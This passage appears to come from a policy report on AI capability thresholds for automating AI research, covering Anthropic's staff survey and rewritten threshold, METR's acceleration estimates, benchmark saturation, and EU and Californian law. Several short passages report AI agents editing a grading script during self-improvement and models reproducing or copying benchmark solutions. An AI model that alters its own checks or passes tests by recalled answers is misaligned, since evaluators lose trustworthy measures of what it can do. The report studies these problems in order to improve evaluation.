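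The harder version seems to measure something the original missed. If its starting code is the expert solution that set the original cut-off, that code already runs four times as fast as the unoptimised code. Mythos 5's total speed-up would then be about 33 times (4 × 8.4), less than half of what it achieved from the slower starting point. Opus 5's total would be about 57 times, much closer to its original result. Opus 5 may be better at finding improvements in code that already looks good, or at continuing without encouragement from the prompt. But Anthropic did not publish error margins for these scores, so the gap between the models could be partly chance.

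Even if the models really do differ, the task no longer works as a warning trigger. Anthropic kept the cut-off at a fourfold speed-up, which represents four to eight hours of expert work, and both models passed it easily. A higher cut-off would separate them, but Anthropic would first need a reason to think that, for example, a 10-fold speed-up matters for automating research in a way that an 8-fold one does not.

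The task is also only one way to compare the two models. Opus 5 did better on the harder training task, while Mythos 5 did better on forecasting and compiler writing. The two score almost the same on Anthropic's overall capability index.

### Sixteen employees

By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that the suites could no longer show that a model was below AI R&D-4. It planned to discontinue the main suite, although it later kept reporting some of the scores for comparison. Its judgement on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

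The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its published summary, the company stated that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

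The original five answers were open to question. Some of the same people had said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it made them only slightly more productive. In ordinary use, Anthropic had also seen Opus 4.6 fail a significant number of research tasks that would have been straightforward for a junior researcher. Staff criticised its judgement, its tendency to stick to a plan when new information came in, and its difficulty with large codebases.

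But the follow-up could only lower the count, because Anthropic did not ask the 11 people who had answered "unlikely" whether they had imagined a harder threshold than the real one. Anthropic also had not set a pass mark for the survey in advance. It said only that it would expect many positive answers from most parts of the company if a model were at AI R&D-4.

Who was surveyed also mattered. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 heavy users of Claude Code, none of whom thought the model could fully automate the job. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance as well. Heavy users know the model's abilities better, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Because the mix changed, it is hard to tell from the two surveys whether opinion was shifting.

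Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was weaker than for any earlier model, and thought models would very likely cross the threshold soon. It had prepared for this with Opus 4.5 by promising a risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Each report would meet the AI R&D-4 standard, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic had piloted the format with Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, arguing that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed that pilot, and METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. Because Level 3 security was already in place, Anthropic could meet both duties with these reports, without settling whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The missing test therefore mattered much less for compliance, but the public still had no clear answer about the model's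 ability.

### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic also published a wider risk report in February 2026. In the section on automated research, it argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, because the model was not close to automating AI research. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

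The survey's answer options were a central problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. Even if all 16 employees had chosen this option, the risk could still have been substantial. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

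METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers. Employees read in the survey's introduction that it would help Anthropic rule the next safety level in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Contacting only the employees who gave alarming answers could have added pressure, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR's own trials of AI's effect on software developers also made it doubt that people could judge such effects accurately.

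One number was wrong because one of the five people Anthropic contacted again had never directly said that the threshold was unmet. The correct count after follow-up was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published an updated version of its review that assumed the correction.

METR's broader criticism was that the survey tried to measure full automation, and ruling that out did not rule out the danger. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then become much faster, even though an entry-level researcher might not be fully replaceable. METR also wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

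METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a whole field. This is reasonable support for a judgement in May, but Anthropic had released the model in February, and a trigger that has to work before release can't depend on evidence from public use afterwards.

The review also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR and had the right to veto the whole review or remove sensitive information from it. It used neither power, but METR wanted future reviews to be free of the general veto. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's next risk report, from August 2026, had no outside review at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the trust had the authority to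 ask for one.

### A rewritten threshold

By July 2026, Anthropic was using a different threshold, which a model can reach in either of two ways. One is substitution, meaning that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to the automation of AI research. In its assessments, Anthropic interprets this acceleration as a sustained doubling, due to AI, of the company's pace of progress. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes to its policy.

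There is a good case for the change. The survey showed that employees understood the job described in the old threshold differently, and that job changes as researchers delegate more work to AI. Acceleration is also closer to the danger the threshold is meant to warn of, whether or not AI can replace junior staff. The acceleration condition can be met while people still direct the research, which addresses METR's main criticism of the old approach. The pace of progress also has no maximum, unlike a test score.

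The objection is that Anthropic replaced the threshold soon after predicting that its models would cross it. The new substitution condition is also much harder to meet, because it refers to the entire research staff, including its most senior members, while the old one referred to a single entry-level role. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to meeting the new condition, it stressed that the model could not replace "relatively senior" researchers. That finding would not have settled whether the model could replace someone in an entry-level role.

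Anthropic had already used dramatic acceleration to define AI R&D-5, the level above the one that models were approaching. It had expected that level to need much stronger safeguards, including at least Level 4 security, which is meant to prevent state-level attackers from stealing a model. The rewrite kept a version of this threshold and removed the lower one.

Anthropic also changed a threshold in biology. In a trial where experts planned the reconstruction of a virus with Claude's help, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes as an important warning. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, saying this better represented the difficulty of carrying out such a plan. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the result, but a model now has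 to help considerably more to trigger the warning.

The evidence that Anthropic rewrote the research threshold to escape its duties is weak, because the company was already providing the security and the risk reports that AI R&D-4 required. A stronger complaint is that the change removed an early warning. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would be a major development even if it had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but the new threshold has no separate level for it. Anthropic could have kept the old level as a reporting requirement while adding the new one.

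### Measuring the pace of progress

To judge whether progress has accelerated, Anthropic uses a capability index, a modified version of one from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The underlying method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. In a common form, the expected score is

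*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates models around that difficulty. This resembles METR's time-horizon formula, except that difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of from human working time.

The index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. If a model's ability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, *p* is close to 1 and further improvement hardly changes it, so the harder benchmarks determine the estimate. But like METR's time horizons, the index stays informative only if someone keeps adding harder tests.

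In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic produces the intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The results were above the company's earlier trend, but Anthropic did not think Opus 5 showed any acceleration beyond what it had already seen with an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

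Anthropic also uses internal data on productivity, use of its models and research output. In July, it concluded that AI was speeding up its work substantially, especially well-defined engineering tasks, but had not doubled the overall pace. For competitive reasons, it publishes little of this data. The most important evidence against substitution was more informal. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them.

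Another measure is the share of research that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. This share may reveal automation earlier than the pace of progress does, because Claude could take over a lot of routine work before the company's output doubled. However, the share cannot exceed 100%, and it depends on what counts as leading and how Anthropic weights large and small projects.

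### Has the pace already doubled?

In September, Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the models' effect on that research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

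METR reached a more worrying conclusion after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR put the company's progress on well-defined tasks in October at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the estimated acceleration was 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how much this figure changes with the method.

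| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, using Anthropic's index and including unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR's overall range | 1.3× to 3× |

Unreleased models account for the difference between the first two estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that results from public models alone could still look like a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule out that explanation. If he is right, a regulator who saw only released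 models would have received the warning months late.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's tentative estimate is about 80%, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If *A* is the total acceleration and *s* is AI's share of the increase, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

1 + *s*(*A* − 1)

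times the old pace. With *A* = 1.9 and *s* = 0.8, this gives 1.72, which is below 2. Keeping the same share, the ends of METR's 95% interval give 1.4 and 2.44. The total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 times before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. These figures treat the 80% as exact, although METR considers it very uncertain.

The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so comparing later progress with that period leaves out any speed-up they had by then. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline, 2024. A rule based on acceleration needs a fixed baseline like this, and it needs to specify how long acceleration must last to count as sustained. Progress continues during that wait,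 and six months at double speed produces as much of it as a year at the old rate.

Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood under its policy.

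Employees' own estimates are not conclusive. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, other parts of the work could limit overall progress. Under the speed-up formula used earlier for replication, making about 55% of the work 12 times faster would only double the overall speed. In February, employees had also reported a median productivity gain of 100% with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic saw no comparable change in its overall pace.

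Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision by arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the new threshold even harder to verify than the old suite, for which Anthropic at least published the tasks' descriptions, scores and cut-offs.

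Anthropic has also begun to slow its research without declaring that it has crossed the threshold. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded safety concern had prompted it. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, from the Russian technology site The Geek, describes another measure, a trial rule for the 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training. During that time, staff may use the model for safety research but not for research into more capable AI. Because this applies to every new frontier model, Anthropic doesn't need a capability test to decide when to apply the rule.

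## Unpublished papers, private test sets and successor suites

Evaluators have tried to make tests last longer by keeping tasks secret, replacing old suites with harder ones, adding new questions at regular intervals, and taking research questions from unpublished papers. Most of these methods protect against memorised answers but do less to stop good agents from tying at the top. Some also make it harder to compare scores from one year to the next.

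### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what makes a benchmark last. They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, and checked which of 14 properties, including a benchmark's age, its size and whether its answers were public, were associated with saturation.

For their saturation index, they estimate the uncertainty of the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, on a test of *n* questions as

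√( ( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅) ) / √*n* )

The √*n* adjustment keeps very large benchmarks from dominating. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The formula gives an uncertainty of 3.4 points, much larger than the one-point gap, and the index is 0.92 (very high). Counting all 500 problems in full would reduce the uncertainty to 0.7 points and the index to about 0.14 (low).

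Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The link with size is partly built into the index, because longer tests separate models better whatever the models are like. If a test became four times as long and every model's score stayed the same, the index would be squared, for example from 0.8 to 0.64.

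Hiding the answers made no detectable difference to saturation, but the comparison had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, too few to show that secrecy is useless. If two of the four had saturated, for example, the Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as tests with free answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less prone to saturation than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

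These results only partly carry over to research task suites. The 60 benchmarks are text-only, and just a few test agents. Many have thousands of questions, while the suites described so far have between seven and 75 tasks, so research suites should stop separating the leading models sooner. Age is a poorer guide to when a suite will saturate, since pass rates on RE-Bench rose from 3% to 97% within a year, much faster than a trend measured over five years would suggest. A regulator also can't use a correlation to work out how long a particular suite would have lasted if its designers had kept it secret.

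### What a hidden test still gives away

A developer can learn from its scores on a private test set even if it never sees the tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Weco in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. Each new version worked on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks and could see a public score. The system then graded its solutions on private data and kept the rewrite only if the private grade improved.

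Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent being improved never saw the private data, but the agent rewriting it could read the grades of all earlier versions.

The improvement was at least partly real, since the final version also beat the original on four benchmarks that weren't used to select it, including MLE-bench. Secrecy can't prevent saturation that comes from agents getting better at the work, and it shouldn't. But a developer allowed to submit 99 versions to a regulator's secret test could also end up selecting for that test's quirks. A regulator could limit the number of submissions, or report only a pass or a fail, which reveals much less than a score.

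One of the accepted rewrites also changed a grader. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and the new agent included a patch to prevent this. The patch was harmless, but a secret test is not secure if the agent taking it can access the grading software.

Closed models run on the developer's own servers, so outside evaluators usually have to send their tasks there to test one. They then depend on the company not to keep the tasks. If a duty depends on the test, the company may have a legal right to see it anyway.

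### Two replacements for SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests programming rather than research, but it has the best-documented history of a suite and its successors. OpenAI also used it to track abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework. The original 2023 suite uses problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see.

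Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of them each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this version had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to faults in the test. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem's tests required a specific function name that its description never mentioned. If nobody could solve these 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which the leading model had already nearly reached.

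Some models had prior knowledge of the test problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of problems or their original solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a feature introduced in a later release of the software.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them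 broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%, which means solving about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers judged that about 69 tasks were too easy to pass, mainly because their tests didn't check the whole repair. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or remembered the original solution.

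The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the whole suite, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

Evaluators got consistent scores despite these faults. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, matched OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 when it checked its own setup. A regulator could therefore have independently confirmed a developer's score without knowing what it meant.

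SWE-bench Pro lasted five months as OpenAI's recommended test, less time than most legislatures would need to amend a law. It had the same weakness as the suite it replaced, because its designers also took tasks automatically from the histories of existing software projects. The projects' developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, and these tests often reject other valid solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks from scratch. Making a suite harder doesn't guarantee that it will last longer. For example, two models easily passed the cut-off on Anthropic's harder training task.

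### FML-Bench and the near-tie at the top

FML-Bench is a newer suite that is closer to research. The agent gets working code from a published machine-learning project, in a field such as privacy or continual learning, and tries to improve on the existing method. It can run up to 100 experiments. The evaluators then test its best version on data it has never seen and calculate

max( 0, (*p*ₐ − *p*₀) / |*p*₊ − *p*₋| )

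where *p*ₐ is the agent's result, *p*₀ is the result of the original method, and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the best and worst results theoretically possible. If an agent raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, for example, it scores 0.15.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks. All six used GPT-5.4, so the results compare ways of organising the research rather than models. The AI Scientist v2, which explores many branching lines of experiments, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the result improves, averaged 0.192.

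The 0.001 gap between the two agents is almost certainly too small to mean anything. It would be statistically significant over 18 tasks only if its standard deviation from task to task were about 0.002 or less. The real variation must be much larger, because Autoresearch does well where small changes often help and gets stuck where they rarely do. The two agents also won 58.5% and 57.4% of their comparisons with the other agents. With five opponents and 18 tasks, that is a difference of about one win in 90 comparisons.

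The suite separates these two agents from the other four, but it is harder to tell how much higher an agent could score. In the example of 70% accuracy, even a perfect method would score only 0.30, and for many research problems nobody knows the best achievable result. An average of 0.19 could therefore be near the practical limit or far below it. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the tie could be saturation or only stagnation.

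These results don't show whether FML-Bench separates models, which a regulator would also want to know. The people who design such suites may have a stake in the results. One of FML-Bench's designers works at Weco, which makes AIDE, one of the six agents, although AIDE finished in the middle of the ranking.

### Benchmarks that keep changing

Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly replace or add questions so that models can't have trained on all of them. Akhtar and colleagues still gave LiveBench a saturation index of 0.99, close to the maximum. Its top five models scored around 79% and were within 1.09 points of each other, much less than the estimated uncertainty of about ten points.

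The size of that uncertainty again depends on the adjustment for large benchmarks. If all of LiveBench's 1,000 questions counted in full, the index would be about 0.70, on the border between moderate and high. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new problems, counting every question in full would reduce the index from 0.77 to less than 0.01, so its top models would be clearly distinguishable. The study therefore gives some evidence that refreshed benchmarks can stop separating the leading models, but only the LiveBench result supports this both with and without the adjustment.

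New questions of the same kind and difficulty stop models from relying on remembered answers, but a model that has mastered that kind of question will do well on the new ones too. To keep telling the best models apart, the designers have to make the questions harder. A score of 79% then reflects a different level of ability each year, and a trigger set at 80% becomes harder to reach even though the threshold hasn't changed.

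Research suites change in the same way when their designers expand them. *FML-bench* (2025) described a suite of eight tasks in October 2025. The May 2026 edition had 18 tasks, covering the original eight fields and two more. An average over eight tasks is not directly comparable to an average over 18, even when the scoring formula is the same.

### Research questions from unpublished papers

The suites so far all need a result that software can measure or an answer that someone already knows. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method that needs neither. They took the main research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given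 to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was designed for.

For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra money for GPUs, and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the paper as if they were reviewing a submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human team without seeing the team's work.

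The human comparison costs very little because the researchers were going to do the work anyway, whereas METR has to pay people to spend days on each of its long tasks.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the scaffold, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing.

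The failures were in judgement. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no good solution of this type existed. AI reviewing tools identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

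The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite budget problem and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one way, by finding a dataset in which the change in the data had happened naturally.

Two papers are a very small sample. Neither attempt was accepted, so the Wilson interval for the agent's acceptance rate on similar questions runs from zero to 66%. The agent would have to fail on 35 papers in a row to bring the upper limit below 10%. At $3,000 per paper, the model use would cost up to $105,000. Finding 35 teams willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading would probably be harder than finding the money.

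Graders could also be biased. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already spent months on a different approach to the question. Blind review would avoid this, but reviewers often disagree. When two NeurIPS committees separately reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The bias hardly matters for papers as weak as these two, but it would matter once agents wrote papers close to the standard for acceptance, which is where a trigger would probably be set. Having a second expert who had not worked on the question grade the same papers would at least show how large the disagreement was.

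The researchers disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also asked 12 collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Even people who study agents professionally misjudged which part of the work would be difficult, so a regulator should be cautious about using expert predictions in place of tests.

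Each question is also useful only for a short time, because later models may learn the answer once the human team publishes its paper. One of these two papers is already public. Several models can attempt a question before publication, but next year's models will need new questions. Conferences receive many suitable papers every year, but a new set of questions may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in the acceptance rate could come from the papers instead of the agents.

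Evaluators also need access to the right model. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Testing the public version would have revealed little about what the company could do internally.

A shadow evaluation comes closer to a rule-in test than any of the task suites, because an agent that repeatedly produced acceptable papers would clearly be doing research. An agent's failure is less reassuring, because AI can speed up research without doing all of it, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that frontier AI development may depend less on open-ended research than on steadily improving measurable results.

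### Problems nobody has solved

The answer to an unsolved problem can't leak, because nobody has it. Such problems are useful for testing only if a solution is easy to check, as with a computer-verified proof or a program whose speed anyone can measure. Engineering problems with a numerical goal and no known best solution partly share this protection. One example is the public contest to speed up NanoGPT training, which METR and OpenAI both use.

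In another example, Srikanth and colleagues had four agents each try three times to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, and measured how much better its forecasts became. The two agents produced by the automatic rewriting process found the same type of improvement every time, with nearly identical gains. The agent that process started from and Weco's human-designed agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

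The task clearly separated the two stronger agents from the two weaker ones, but it could not separate the stronger two from each other, even though it has no answer key and no stated maximum. Those two may have reached the limit of what is possible, or got stuck in the same place because one was a later version of the other. Once someone publishes the successful change, future agents can copy it, so the task no longer tests whether they can find it themselves.

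Harder unsolved problems are more likely to produce only scores of zero, as METR's evaluation-design task did. Even if an agent solves none of 20 such problems, the Wilson interval for its success rate on similar ones extends to 16%. The first success would be impressive but might come too late to serve as a warning. It would also be hard to interpret, since a problem may be unsolved because many experts failed at it or because hardly anyone tried.

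### Linking one edition to the next

If a suite has to change regularly, a regulator needs a way to tell whether 60% on the new edition is better or worse than 80% on the old one. A standard method in educational testing is to keep some of the old questions in the new test. The shared questions show how much harder the new ones are.

The calculation can use the formula behind Anthropic's capability index. With *a* set to 1, it links ability *θ*, difficulty *b* and success rate *p* by

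*θ* − *b* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Suppose all the old tasks have difficulty zero and the new edition combines some of them with new, harder tasks. A reference agent solves 80% of the shared tasks, so its ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. It solves 50% of the new tasks, so their difficulty must also be 1.386. An original trigger of 85% on the old tasks corresponds to an ability of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.735. An agent at that level would solve about 59% of the new tasks, so that score becomes the new trigger.

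If the shared tasks have leaked and the reference agent has learned some of the answers, it might solve 95% of them although its ability has not changed. The calculation then puts both its ability and the difficulty of the new tasks at 2.944. The pass mark on the new tasks falls to 23%, and the trigger fires for agents far below the intended level. If the new tasks leak instead, the reference agent might solve 80% of both groups. The groups then look equally difficult, so the pass mark stays at 85% and the trigger fires too late.

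The link can also be imprecise even without a leak. If the reference agent solves eight of only ten shared tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 49% to 94%. Depending on the true rate, the new pass mark could be from about 25% to 85%. Testing many reference agents of different abilities would narrow this range, as long as they all use comparable scaffolds.

To check for leaks, evaluators can include models that finished training before anyone wrote the shared tasks. If newer models have improved much more on the shared tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty, the newer models have probably seen the shared ones. But the oldest models, which are the safest from leaks, may be too weak to solve any of the new tasks, and then they can't help measure how difficult those tasks are.

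Evaluators can't reuse a shadow evaluation's questions once the papers are public, but they could run last year's agent on this year's papers to see whether the new questions are harder. This requires developers to keep old models available. It also assumes that the old agent gets at least some papers accepted, and the two agents tested so far got none accepted.

The shared tasks must also still be informative when the new edition arrives. If the reference agent solves all of them, *p* is 1 and the formula gives no finite ability, so evaluators can't link the two editions. They therefore have to introduce a successor while the old suite can still distinguish between agents. For SWE-bench Pro, that would have meant having one ready within a few months.

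## Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both decide which developers they cover mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model, and both let the developer choose most of the tests. Neither ties a legal duty to a score on a research task suite. The EU law comes closer to a capability trigger, because the European Commission can add benchmarks to the law's criteria and a panel of scientists can issue an alert about a particular model.

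### A number for computing

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are broadly capable models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

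The only number in the article is a presumption. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

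A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will meet the Act's computing threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act expects developers to know in advance, since they have to set computing aside for a large training run. They must notify the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. They may then argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Developers can't predict scores on a research task suite with the same certainty. Nobody could have calculated GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench in advance, for example, because it depended so heavily on the scaffold.

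But computing is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between them changes. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in three years with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The operation count also doesn't reflect improvements made after training. Famou-Agent, for example, gained 16 points on MLE-bench without any change to the underlying model.

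A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, because the legal definition refers to the most advanced models, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. As training runs grow, more companies will train models with over 10²⁵ operations that are far from the most advanced.

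### Benchmarks as evidence

The legal definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, so unlike a fixed pass mark, the standard rises without an amendment when a stronger model appears. But it becomes hard to apply once tests saturate. If the leading model scores 97% on a test suite and a dozen weaker models score about the same, all of them seem to match the most advanced model. A regulator relying on that suite would classify too many models as having high-impact capabilities, or would have to use other evidence.

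Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission uses when it decides for itself whether to designate a model. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, the types of input and output, and the number of business and individual users. Another criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, as well as how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

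A high score on PaperBench or METR's tasks could therefore support a designation, but no score would be enough to decide it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the decision as an overall assessment and states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding by themselves, but a developer could cite this one as a good argument against using a saturated test, since a test on which all the leading models tie predicts little about how they differ.

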